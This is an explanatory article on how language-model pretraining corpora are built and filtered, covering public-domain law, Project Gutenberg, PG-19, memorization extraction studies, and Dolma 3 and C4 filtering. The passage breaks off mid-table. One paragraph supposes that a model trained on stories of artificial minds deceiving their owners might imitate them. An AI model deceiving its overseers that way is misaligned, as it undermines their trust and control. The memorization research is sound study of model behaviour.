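# Public-domain texts as training data, and what filtering a pretraining corpus for safety does

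## How a language model is trained on text, and what a filter can remove

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of texts that its developers assemble. Most of a modern corpus comes from the web, and a smaller part comes from books too old to be under copyright. Both sources contain material that developers may not want a model to learn from, such as racial abuse or instructions for making a weapon. Filtering a corpus for safety means finding that material and removing it before training.

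### The stages of training

Models read text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, in the definition that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, use in their account of a large corpus of freely usable text. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, consists of one exercise: given all the tokens so far, predict the next one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make this quantity smaller:

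loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the actual token at position t. Suppose the corpus contains "the old man lit his pipe", and the model gives "pipe" a probability of 20%. That token adds −ln 0.2, about 1.61, to the sum. At 50% it would add only 0.69, so training adjusts the parameters slightly to make "pipe" more probable. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or decent. Anything that helps with prediction tends to end up in the parameters, including grammar, chemistry and the way certain pamphleteers argue.

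*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites roughly 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. It notes that recent production systems use hundreds or thousands, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would be trained on 140 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models of that size, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. A corpus that large is too long for people to read, so any filter has to be automatic.

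Many developers now add a shorter stage called midtraining, or annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the former and more than the latter. Its text is more specialised (code, mathematics, question-and-answer material), though the mixture still includes general text. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, also falls quickly during this stage. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists extending the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as another purpose of midtraining. The term is recent and still loosely defined; according to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. This looseness matters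 for filtering because a developer who says "we filtered the pretraining data" may have cleaned a web crawl thoroughly and then added unfiltered documents during midtraining.

These stages produce a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer or four more questions, as on an exam paper. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, usually with far less data. Learning to refuse does not remove what the model learned earlier. Filtering is appealing, at least in principle, because post-training may have less to suppress if the model was never trained on the removed text.

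### Which texts anyone may use

A work is in the public domain when no copyright protects it. The copyright may have expired, the owner may have given up the rights, or the law may never have granted any, as with text that US federal employees write as part of their jobs. A work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. The Public Domain Review, in *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2026?*, distinguishes three main regimes, of which the American and European ones matter most here.

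In the United States, copyright in a book published before 1978 lasts at most 95 years and runs to the end of a calendar year. Books published in 1930, including William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, therefore entered the public domain on 1 January 2026. In LLRX's *January 1 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025), Jennifer Jenkins and James Boyle of Duke Law School suggest adding 96 to a book's year of publication to find the year it enters the public domain.

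Many later American books are also in the public domain because their owners did not renew the copyright in time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 6A* explains that the first term lasted 28 years and that the owner had to file for a second before it ended. Congress later made renewal automatic, but only for copyrights from 1964 onward, according to the office's *Extension of Copyright Terms*. Older works without a renewal lost protection permanently, except for certain foreign works whose copyright the United States restored in 1996.

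The New York Public Library (NYPL) had the government's printed catalogues of copyright registrations converted into searchable data. NYPL's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) counts about 642,000 registered books, of which owners renewed 162,000, or 25%. The other 480,000 or so are probably in the public domain. About 79,000 of these were registered from 1923 to 1930, according to the library's yearly figures, and would be in the public domain by now anyway under the 95-year rule. Roughly 400,000 books therefore depend on the missing renewal alone for their public-domain status.

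The exact renewal rate is uncertain. For 1953 to 1963, the library assumed a rate of 27% because the catalogue had begun to mix books with pamphlets. Carlstone's *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932* puts the rate for that year at 26% to 33%, compared with 21% in the library's table. Carlstone leaves out foreign registrations, which may explain part of the gap. An older, often repeated figure of 7% came from counting advertisements and telephone directories along with books.

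Listing the titles in the public domain is even harder than counting them. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that no official database of public-domain works exists, and that matching copyright renewals to original registrations is difficult, partly because the Copyright Office reused its identifying numbers. Even a book that is certainly in the public domain may exist only on paper, or in a scanned collection that does not allow bulk downloads.

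In the European Union, *Directive 2006/116/EC* (2006) instead protects a work for the author's life plus 70 years, counted from the 1 January after the death. An anonymous work is protected for 70 years from publication. If a work comes from outside the Union and its author is not an EU national, protection ends no later than it does in the country of origin. Copyright can end a decade apart under the two systems. W. Somerset Maugham published *Cakes and Ale* in 1930 and died in 1965, so the novel is out of copyright in the United States but stays protected in life-plus-70 countries until 2036. Project Gutenberg, the volunteer library of digitised books, clears its titles under American rules, according to its *Copyright How-To*.

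Openly licensed text, unlike public-domain text, is still under copyright, but the owner permits reuse on published terms. Kandpal and colleagues accept a licence as open only if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. The Creative Commons licence CC BY, which requires attribution, qualifies, but licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions do not. A licence on a whole dataset can mislead, since it may cover only the compilation and not the texts in it. FineWeb, a widely used corpus of web pages, has an open licence of this sort, and the copyright in each page remains with whoever wrote it.

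A text can be unpleasant regardless of any of this. The LLRX article warns that many works from 1930 contain racist and sexist stereotypes and demeaning language.

### What a safety filter may aim at

That warning concerns toxic language, meaning hateful, abusive, sexual or violent wording. Much of it is visible in the words themselves, so developers can look for it with fairly simple tools. But toxicity also depends on context, since a history of lynching can quote the same words that appeared in pamphlets encouraging it.

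Hazardous knowledge is technical information that could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a pathogen spread more easily. A filter can't recognise it by tone, because it may appear in a politely worded journal article that is mostly useful to people who work on vaccines. Removing the article may not remove the knowledge if the model can piece it together from related papers that the filter left in.

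A filter may also target text that could shape a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it knows. A model trained on many stories in which artificial minds deceive their owners might imitate those characters once it learns in post-training that it is an artificial mind. Some of this material is in old literature, such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers rise up and kill almost everyone. Such texts need not contain abuse or usable instructions, so a toxicity filter might not catch them.

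Each aim needs its own measurement. Researchers can count abusive outputs, test the model's knowledge of virology, or place it in a situation where deception would give it an advantage. Success on one measurement is weak evidence about the others.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Most modern filters rely on a classifier, a model that reads a document and gives it a score for some property, say between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it. (A blocklist, which drops any page containing a listed word, is a very crude classifier with only two possible scores.)

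A false positive is a document that the test wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but didn't. Kandpal and colleagues got false positives when they searched web pages for Creative Commons markers, because some pages credited one openly licensed photograph but were otherwise unlicensed. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. When harmful text is rare, a classifier can have high recall but low precision. In an invented example, a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 harmful ones (0.1%). The classifier flags 95% of the harmful documents and 2% of the rest. Filtering therefore removes 950 harmful documents and 19,980 harmless ones, and leaves 50 harmful ones in the corpus. Recall is 95%, but precision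 is about 4.5% (950 of 20,930).

So more than nineteen of every twenty removed documents were harmless. Whether that makes the filter a bad one depends on which harmless documents it removes. It removes 2% of the clean text and reduces the share of harmful documents from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,600. Losing a random 2% would matter little, but false positives usually cluster around the filter's subject, so a hazardous-knowledge filter with these numbers might remove a large share of ordinary microbiology.

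Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table adds two more settings for the same imaginary classifier, also with invented rates.

| Threshold | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmful left | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 990 | 99,900 | 10 | 99% | 1.0% |
| Middle | 950 | 19,980 | 50 | 95% | 4.5% |
| High | 700 | 999 | 300 | 70% | 41% |

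At the low threshold, the filter discards a tenth of the corpus to catch 40 more harmful documents. At the high threshold, it keeps nearly all the harmless text but misses 300 harmful documents. A developer can reduce this tradeoff by using a low threshold first, then running a slower, more accurate classifier on only the flagged documents.

Precision also depends on the corpus. If 5% of the documents were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same classifier at the middle setting would have a precision of about 71%. Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, and a filter tuned on web pages may perform quite differently on Victorian novels.

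Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to find the harmful documents that the classifier missed. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the invented corpus would contain about ten harmful ones, far too few to tell a recall of 95% from one of 85%. Developers usually test the classifier on a smaller, human-labelled collection with a higher share of harmful text, and hope that the real corpus resembles it.

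### Isolating the effect of a filter

A filter can score well on all these measures and still make no difference to the finished model. To find out whether it makes a difference, researchers have to train models themselves. Comparing an existing model from a developer who filters with one from a developer who does not reveals little about the filter's effect, because the models will also differ in size, data, post-training and much else.

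The cleaner design trains two models, one on the full corpus and the other on the filtered version. Both have the same architecture and starting parameters, and both go through the same training procedure for the same number of steps. If the filter is the only difference between the two runs, then any difference between the trained models that exceeds the ordinary variation between runs is the filter's effect.

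Filtering makes the corpus smaller, so researchers must either add other harmless text or repeat some documents during training, and each choice introduces a small difference between the models. To check whether the content of the removed text matters, they can train a third model on a corpus that has lost the same number of documents at random. If it differs from the unfiltered model as much as the filtered one does, the content of the removed text was not the cause. Two runs on identical data can also differ by chance when the starting parameters or the order of documents differ, so confirming a small effect takes several pairs of filtered and unfiltered models.

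Kandpal and colleagues report both kinds of comparison. They compared their 7-billion-parameter models with Meta's Llama models of the same size and similar computing budget. The results show that openly licensed text can produce a competitive model, but not how much the choice of text contributed. To measure that, they compared their corpus with other open collections in a controlled setting. Full-size controlled comparisons require training two or more large models instead of one, so researchers tend to use small models, and the effects they find may not hold at the scale of a commercial system.

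## Project Gutenberg as a library and a training corpus, since 1971

In 1971 Michael Hart, a student at the University of Illinois, typed the US Declaration of Independence into a university mainframe and shared the file with other people on its network. The operators had let him use the machine almost without limit, and he wanted to give something valuable in return. He planned to make the 10,000 most consulted books available electronically by the end of the century, at little or no cost to readers. Until 1989 he entered the texts by hand. Scanners and optical character recognition (OCR, the conversion of page images into text) then made the work faster, and other volunteers gradually took it over.

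Michael Hart, who died in 2011, created Project Gutenberg, the oldest digital library. Its home page, *Free eBooks*, listed 79,646 books in October 2026. Developers of language models like these books because they are long, clean and almost all free of US copyright.

### How a book gets in

A volunteer first chooses a book. Project Gutenberg accepts any title that meets its collection policy and that somebody wants to work on, so the contents depend heavily on the tastes of the people who turn up. The project then checks that the book is in the public domain in the United States and keeps a record of the clearance. (A few living authors, such as Cory Doctorow, let the library distribute books that are still under copyright. A developer who wants only public-domain text has to check each book's record.)

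Next the volunteer scans the pages, or takes scans from another digitisation project, and runs OCR on them. OCR always leaves errors, such as "tlie" for "the", so most books go through Distributed Proofreaders, a website Charles Franks founded in 2000. A proofreader there corrects the OCR text of a single page against the scan shown beside it. Several people check each page, and another volunteer joins the pages into a book and prepares it for the library. Distributed Proofreaders had finished 50,000 titles by December 2025, equal to more than 60% of the library's present size.

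This makes Gutenberg's text unusual. Much larger collections of scanned books exist, but mostly as raw OCR that nobody has corrected.

### What the library holds

Gerlach and Font-Clos (2018) give the fullest description of the library's contents in *A standardized Project Gutenberg corpus for statistical analysis of natural language*. They processed 55,905 books, almost the whole library as of July 2018. English accounted for 81% of the books, followed by French (5%), Finnish (3.3%) and German (2.8%). The rest were in 52 other languages. Finnish probably ranks ahead of German because of an energetic group of Finnish volunteers. Of the 22 languages on the paper's chart, only Chinese, Tagalog and Japanese come from outside Europe.

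English dominates even more by word count, with 2.8 billion of about 3 billion words. The figures for some other languages are unreliable. Chinese comes ninth on the chart but is missing from the paper's list of languages with more than a million words, probably because the software finds words mainly by looking for spaces, which Chinese doesn't use between words.

The most common subject label is fiction. Volunteers also sort some of the books onto thematic "bookshelves". The largest was science fiction, with 1,341 books, compared with 493 for the British humour magazine *Punch* and 33 for physics. Science fiction is well represented partly because the copyrights on many pulp magazines from the 1930s to 1950s were never renewed. This matters for any filter that targets stories about rebellious machines, which are common in old science fiction.

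The dates are harder to establish because the library's records do not include the year of first publication. Gerlach and Font-Clos counted each book under every year in which its author was alive and over 20. The counts peak around 1900 and continue to 2000, but this method makes the library look more modern than it is. It counts each Dickens novel under every year from 1833 to 1869, and it counts a novel from 1920 under the 1960s if its author was still alive then.

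Few of Project Gutenberg's books were published after 1930. In 2018, American copyright still covered books published from 1923 onward, apart from special cases such as those whose copyrights had not been renewed. Eight more years of books have become available since. A model trained only on these books would learn almost nothing about DNA, computers or the Second World War.

### Automated downloads, the trademark and the German case

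In its *Terms of Use*, Project Gutenberg reserves the website for human readers and threatens to block any address that appears to use automated tools. Its *Information About Robot Access to our Pages* allows two exceptions, so a developer can obtain the entire library without breaking the rules. Anyone may set up a private mirror of the whole collection, or use wget, a free download program, to fetch selected file types from a special address. The *Mirroring How-To* recommends rsync, a program that copies only the files that have changed, because the collection has around 2 million files and new books arrive almost daily.

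The name "Project Gutenberg" is a registered trademark, and Project Gutenberg forbids commercial use and redistribution under it. The trademark doesn't cover the library's public-domain texts, such as *Moby-Dick*, so a company may legally sell one if it first removes every reference to the project. Some volunteers object when companies do this. People who build training corpora have a separate reason to remove the licence text, which appears in every file. A model would otherwise be trained on nearly the same legal paragraphs tens of thousands of times.

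In December 2015, PGLAF, the foundation behind Project Gutenberg, learned that the German publisher S. Fischer Verlag had sued it in Frankfurt over 18 ebooks. On the advice of its American lawyers, PGLAF refused to remove or block the books, according to infoDOCKET's *Court Order Blocks Access to Project Gutenberg in Germany* (2018). TeleRead's *Project Gutenberg blocks German users after court rules in favor of Holtzbrinck* (2018) names the authors as Heinrich Mann (died 1950), Thomas Mann (died 1955) and Alfred Döblin (died 1957). Their books were free to copy in the United States but still protected in Germany, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

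The court held that German law applied because the site offered German texts that people in Germany could read. Project Gutenberg responded in 2018 by blocking all access from Germany, and a higher court upheld the judgment the next year. Under the October 2021 settlement, described in PGLAF's *Lawsuit is Settled*, Germans regained access to the site except for books by the three authors, which stay blocked until their German copyright expires. Heinrich Mann's had already expired, and Project Gutenberg's catalogue page for Thomas Mann's novella *Der Tod in Venedig* lists the end of 2025 as the expiry date for his. By the same rule, Döblin's copyright runs to the end of 2027. A German company that copies an American mirror today could still copy books that are under copyright in Germany.

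### A standard copy for researchers

Linguists had used Gutenberg texts for more than 25 years before anyone published a standard version. Gerlach and Font-Clos complain that most studies used no more than about 20 books, that virtually all of the studies included *Moby-Dick*, and that each team cleaned the files in its own way. Two studies of Gutenberg data could therefore disagree just because they used different text.

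Their program makes a local mirror and stores each book in four forms. The first is the raw file. The second is the text without its header and licence, which the program finds by searching for known marker phrases. The third is a list of the words in order, in lowercase, leaving out anything that contains a digit or symbol. This removes stray page numbers, but also every date. The fourth is a table of how often each word occurs. Only the second form suits a language model, since a model trained on the word lists would not learn punctuation.

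The paper measures how much two books differ by comparing their word frequencies, p and q, with a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its usage over more words. D is 0 when two books use every word equally often and 1 when they have no word in common. For each of the 20 authors in the test, two books by the same author were closer than two books by different authors. Books from different periods differed clearly only when the periods were far apart and the later one fell after 1900. Even that result is doubtful, because after 1930 copyright law changed which kinds of books could enter the library.

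Gerlach and Font-Clos warn of other problems in the collection. The program removes files with duplicate identification numbers, but two editions of the same novel have different numbers, so both remain. The collection also mixes genres, so a change over time may only reflect a change in the proportion of, say, poetry. Gerlach and Font-Clos froze a copy dated 18 July 2018 so that other researchers could repeat their work on identical text.

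### PG-19 and its missing words

A year later, researchers at the AI company DeepMind turned part of the library into a benchmark for language models. Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019), in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, wanted to test whether a model could use information from much earlier in a text. The documents in existing benchmarks were too short for that, because models could already use several thousand words of context. Documents in the Billion Word Benchmark were single sentences averaging 27 words, and the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103 averaged 3,600.

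PG-19 contains 28,752 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919, with about 2 billion words in total and an average of 69,000 per book. Rae and colleagues left out short texts. They chose the 100-year cutoff to avoid complications with international copyright, but it doesn't avoid all of them. *Der Tod in Venedig* was published in 1912, so it would have met the cutoff even though a German court was forbidding downloads of it at the time.

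They scored models by perplexity per word, e^(L/n), where L is the total loss over the test text and n is its number of words. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. Their own design kept a compressed record of older text that an earlier design, the TransformerXL, would have discarded. It reached 33.6, a modest improvement on the TransformerXL's 36.3. Researchers continued to use the benchmark after they had moved on from the model.

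In the released version of PG-19, placeholders replace words on a list of offensive terms from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator. This early content filter is a blocklist that removes individual words rather than whole books.

The replacement removes the listed spellings, so a model trained only on PG-19 would have no examples of those words and would be unlikely to produce them. But the rest of the sentence stays. If a novelist used a slur for some group and wrote that its members were lazy by nature, the model still trains on that claim, with a placeholder where the slur was. It may even learn the placeholder as the name of a despised people. A Victorian treatise that ranks races by skull size passes through unchanged if its vocabulary is polite, as does an insult from 1850 that modern broadcasters don't know.

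The filter also damages harmless text. Frederick Douglass quoted slaveholders' abuse to expose it, and replacing their words with a placeholder weakens the passage. Other words have changed meaning, so a list that includes "queer" will blank it out in hundreds of Victorian sentences where it just means "odd". A model trained on the filtered text may be less abusive, but filtering alone gives little reason to expect it to be less prejudiced.

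### Gutenberg among other book corpora

PG-19 soon became training data for much larger models. EleutherAI, a research group, included it in *The Pile* (2021), an 825 GiB English corpus drawn from 22 sources, presumably with the placeholders intact. The Pile has two other collections of books, and training passes over all three more than once, which gives them more weight than their raw size would.

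| Component of the Pile | Origin of the books | Raw size | Passes | Share of the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PG-19 | Project Gutenberg, before 1919 | 10.88 GiB | 2.5 | 2.17% |
| BookCorpus2 | Self-published ebooks | 6.30 GiB | 1.5 | 0.75% |
| Books3 | Pirated copies | 100.96 GiB | 1.5 | 12.07% |

These collections are easy to confuse, but their legal positions are quite different. BookCorpus2 is a successor to BookCorpus, which university researchers assembled in 2015 from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. The books were free, but their authors kept the copyright, and the site's terms did not allow the copying. BookCorpus contains a lot of romance, science fiction and fantasy. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT both trained on it. Rae and colleagues put BookCorpus at 11,000 books, though a later count found only about 7,000.

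Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent, many of them recent and under copyright. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, list Meta's Llama models among those trained on it. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) note in *Memorization* that earlier Llama models were also trained on Project Gutenberg. It is therefore hard to tell which collection a Llama model's knowledge of an old novel came from. Kandpal and colleagues included Gutenberg in the Common Pile, but not the pirated copies in Books3.

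Gutenberg's share of training corpora has shrunk as those corpora have grown. Books in the 2018 figures average roughly 54,000 words. If newer additions are about as long, the present 79,646 books contain about 4.3 billion words. An English word takes perhaps 1.3 tokens on average. Foreign words tend to take more, and Gerlach and Font-Clos did not count punctuation or numbers, so 6 billion tokens is a reasonable guess for the whole library.

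The library's roughly 6 billion tokens would make up about 0.04% of a modern corpus of some 15 trillion. PG-19's share of the Pile was over fifty times as large. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass over every book in the library would be enough to train a model of only about 300 million parameters.

### Why famous books count for more

The 0.04% figure is probably a fair guide to how little most of the library matters, but it's misleading for famous books, because they also appear elsewhere in the training data. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* is on school websites, in other ebook collections and in many pages of quotations. It has roughly 27,000 words, or 35,000 tokens, so even a thousand copies would come to only 35 million tokens and would hardly change any percentage. But that much repetition would make a model much more likely to memorize the text. Developers remove duplicates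 before training, though they can miss different editions and partial quotations.

Researchers detect memorization by trying to get the text back out. Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t = 51 to 100

One test for memorization calculates the probability that a model will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly, by multiplying the probabilities it gives each correct token. Training raises these same next-token probabilities. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, which is very high for ordinary prose, the probability for the whole passage would still be only 0.5%. In this test, a passage counts as memorized when that probability is at least 0.1%. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, which has been in the American public domain since 2021,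 one of the first Llama models reached 35%, so it would reproduce the passage exactly in about one of every three attempts.

They repeated this test every ten characters through 200 books from Books3, on 14 models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized less than 2% of the text of most of the books. It had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Given only the novel's first sentence, it wrote hundreds of nearly exact pages, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The novel has been out of copyright in Europe since 2021 but is protected in the United States until 2045, so websites in some countries can legally host copies that an American crawler then collects.

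One of the controls in the 2025 study shows how a model can learn old text from sources other than the book being tested. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books. When the researchers tested it on a recent one, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only four short passages. These contained famous quotations that are all over the internet, including lines from the King James Bible, so Phi 4 had evidently learned them elsewhere.

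Exact matching also misses a lot, because a single changed comma counts as a failure. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, included close matches by adding up their probabilities. For one *Gatsby* passage, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model gave the exact wording a probability of 14%. Adding two slightly different versions brought the total to almost 36%. Estimating such totals by repeated sampling can take 100,000 attempts per passage. Their method follows only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and produces a guaranteed minimum for the total with about as much computation as 20 attempts.

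Ma and colleagues tested Llama models on Gutenberg's own books. They gave a model 500 tokens from a book, compared its next 30 tokens with the original, then moved 30 tokens further on and repeated the test. The score was the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two passages share divided by the number that occur in either. It ignores word order, and unrelated English passages can score slightly above zero because they share common words. On *Alice*, Llama 3.1 70B had a perfect median score. The slightly older Llama 3 70B, starting from 500 tokens and continuing from its own output, wrote out a close version of the entire book.

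In a larger test with 32 books, better-known titles scored higher. The correlation between a book's score and its number of ratings on the book-review website Goodreads was 0.5. *The Communist Manifesto* scored highest at 0.95, followed by *Alice* at 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* at 0.76. This fits the idea that more copies of a text lead to more memorization, but it's far from proof, because the correlation accounts for only a quarter of the variation and nobody counted the copies. *The Time Machine* had more ratings than *Alice* but a lower score. Some of the obscure books may have been missing from the training data.

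The same study found that post-training had concealed the memorized text without removing it. The version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained to follow instructions scored close to zero on all nine books in the first test. Ma and colleagues then trained it briefly on 500 passages from other Gutenberg books, and its score on *Alice* rose to about 90%. There was no similar rise for two books added to the library after the model's training data ended, so the extra training had not merely taught the model to imitate old prose.

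Deleting an obscure pamphlet from Project Gutenberg may keep it from the model, because the library's copy could be the only one online. But putting a placeholder in one copy of *Huckleberry Finn* doesn't affect the others. To keep a model from learning a famous text, a developer would also have to find it throughout the web crawl, including excerpts and misquotations.

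## Web crawls and the content filters built for them, since 2019

Most web corpora start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Its snapshots, now roughly monthly, contain billions of pages each, but most of the text is useless for training. Google researchers built the corpus C4 from one snapshot, and their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), describes the raw text as largely gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates.

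Corpus builders discard nearly all of a crawl, and removing harmful text is a small part of the work. One example is Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, built to train its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how long each step took and how many pages it removed.

### One page on its way into Dolma 3

When Common Crawl's software visits a web page, such as a clinic's 600-word explanation of how to avoid sexually transmitted infections, it saves the page's HTML, including the menus and the cookie notice. A page that stays online for years ends up in many snapshots. Dolma 3 combines 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from 2013 to the end of 2024, with 252.6 billion documents in total.

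A program then extracts the readable text. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text files, but these contain a lot of leftover menu text. The Dolma 3 team used the raw pages instead. The developers of a Turkish model did so for the same reason, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026).

A series of simple rules comes next.

| Step | What it removes | Share of original pages | Share of processing time |
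| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web address | Known spam and adult sites, and addresses with banned words | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters or too many symbols | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves a lot | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Line clean-up | Pages with little left after deletion of lines such as "items in cart" | 2.8% | 10.0% |
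| Language | Pages that score below 0.65 for English | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Odd sentences | Pages with under five sentences, or with many suspicious ones | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Quality classifiers | Nothing (they only add scores) | 0% | 24.6% |

Together these steps remove about 85% of the pages and leave 38.7 billion. More than half of Common Crawl is in languages other than English, but the language figure is low because the earlier rules, which suit English text, had probably already removed most of those pages.

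Only the address filter screens for objectionable content, and it removes less than 1% of the pages. The clinic's page should pass unless its address contains a banned word. Some banned strings also match inside longer words, so they need to be chosen carefully. For example, a rule against the letters "sex" would block the University of Sussex.

Filters meant to remove junk can also remove literature. C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, so it lost most lines of a typical poem. A widely copied rule from DeepMind's 2021 corpus MassiveText drops documents of more than 100,000 words. *Moby-Dick* has about 210,000, so the rule would drop a web page containing the whole novel.

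### Removing the copies

The Dolma 3 team next computed a short numerical fingerprint of each document's text and kept one document per fingerprint. This removed about two thirds of the remaining pages, leaving 12.8 billion. The step reduces identical copies of the clinic's page from different snapshots to one, but it keeps a copy with a new date at the bottom because the fingerprint is different.

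A method called MinHash finds such near-copies without comparing every pair of documents. It treats each document as a set of five-token sequences. The similarity s of two documents is again the Jaccard similarity, applied here to these sequences instead of single tokens. A hash function assigns every sequence a random-looking number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is equal to s. Dolma 3 uses 286 hash functions in 26 groups of 11, and treats two documents as possible duplicates if all 11 numbers agree in at least one group:

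P(match) = 1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

At a similarity of 0.8, the probability is 90%, but at 0.6 it is 9%. The program then checks the actual similarity of the matched documents and keeps the most recently crawled version. This step removed another 23% of pages and left 9.8 billion.

To make the job manageable, the team divided the documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately, so the program can't match near-copies in different parts. If the division was random, 32 slightly different copies of a chapter of *Alice* could survive, one in each part. A last step deletes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, but it keeps at least one copy and also works on separate parts. A famous text may therefore still occur dozens of times in the corpus, even after aggressive deduplication.

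### Quality scores and the final mixture

Two small classifiers then sort the pages by topic and quality. Both use fastText, a program that represents a document as the average of numerical values for its words and short phrases. It is very fast but mostly ignores word order. One classifier assigns each page to one of 24 topics, such as health, literature or adult content. The other learned to recognise quality from examples of good text (chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations) and bad text (ordinary web pages).

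The team ranked the pages within each topic, so a clinic's page only had to score well against other health pages. It then discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web pages, or one in 80 of the original documents, contributed to the final mixture.

To choose the share of each topic, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and tested them on knowledge, mathematics and code. They then used a regression to predict which mixture would do best. The chosen mixture has far more science and software text than the crawl. Web pages make up 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Most of the rest is mathematics, with 0.04% from Wikipedia and its textbook project, Wikibooks.

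Dolma 3 has no separate collection of novels or other old books. Books made up 27% of the training mixture that DeepMind drew from MassiveText four years earlier. A model trained on Dolma 3 learns old literature mainly from copies and quotations on the web.

Much of the Dolma 3 recipe comes from two 2024 corpora, FineWeb and DCLM. FineWeb, built by Hugging Face, contains about 15 trillion tokens of web text. DCLM came from a research project that kept the model and training procedure the same so that teams could compare ways of filtering. Most of Dolma 3's rules come from DCLM, as does the design of its quality classifier.

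### C4's blocklist, 2019

C4 had a much cruder content filter than any of these. Its builders removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a public list compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so C4 would not contain the clinic's page.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing under 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens.

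The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the pages that stayed, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list and listed words occur independently. A page of n words then survives with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 96% for a page of 400 words but only 0.1% for a book of 69,000 words, the average length in PG-19. Removing whole documents is therefore almost useless for filtering books. PG-19's method of replacing single words at least keeps the rest of the book.

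### The audit of C4

Dodge and colleagues also took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics. A developer may want to remove more than 31% of the pages, because any of the remaining clusters could contain racist abuse.

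The team then searched for 22 types of identity term, such as words for religions, races and sexual orientations. For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and removal:

PMI = log [P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal))]

This is above zero if the list removes pages with the term more often than other pages. Words for sexual orientations had the highest values. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. The list was right about most of these pages, then, but it also removed a large minority of harmless ones. (With so few pages, either percentage could be off by more than ten points.)

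The best-known result concerns dialect. The researchers used an existing model that estimates which variety of American English a text resembles, based on its vocabulary. The model was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data on race.

| Variety assigned by the model | Pages removed by the blocklist |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
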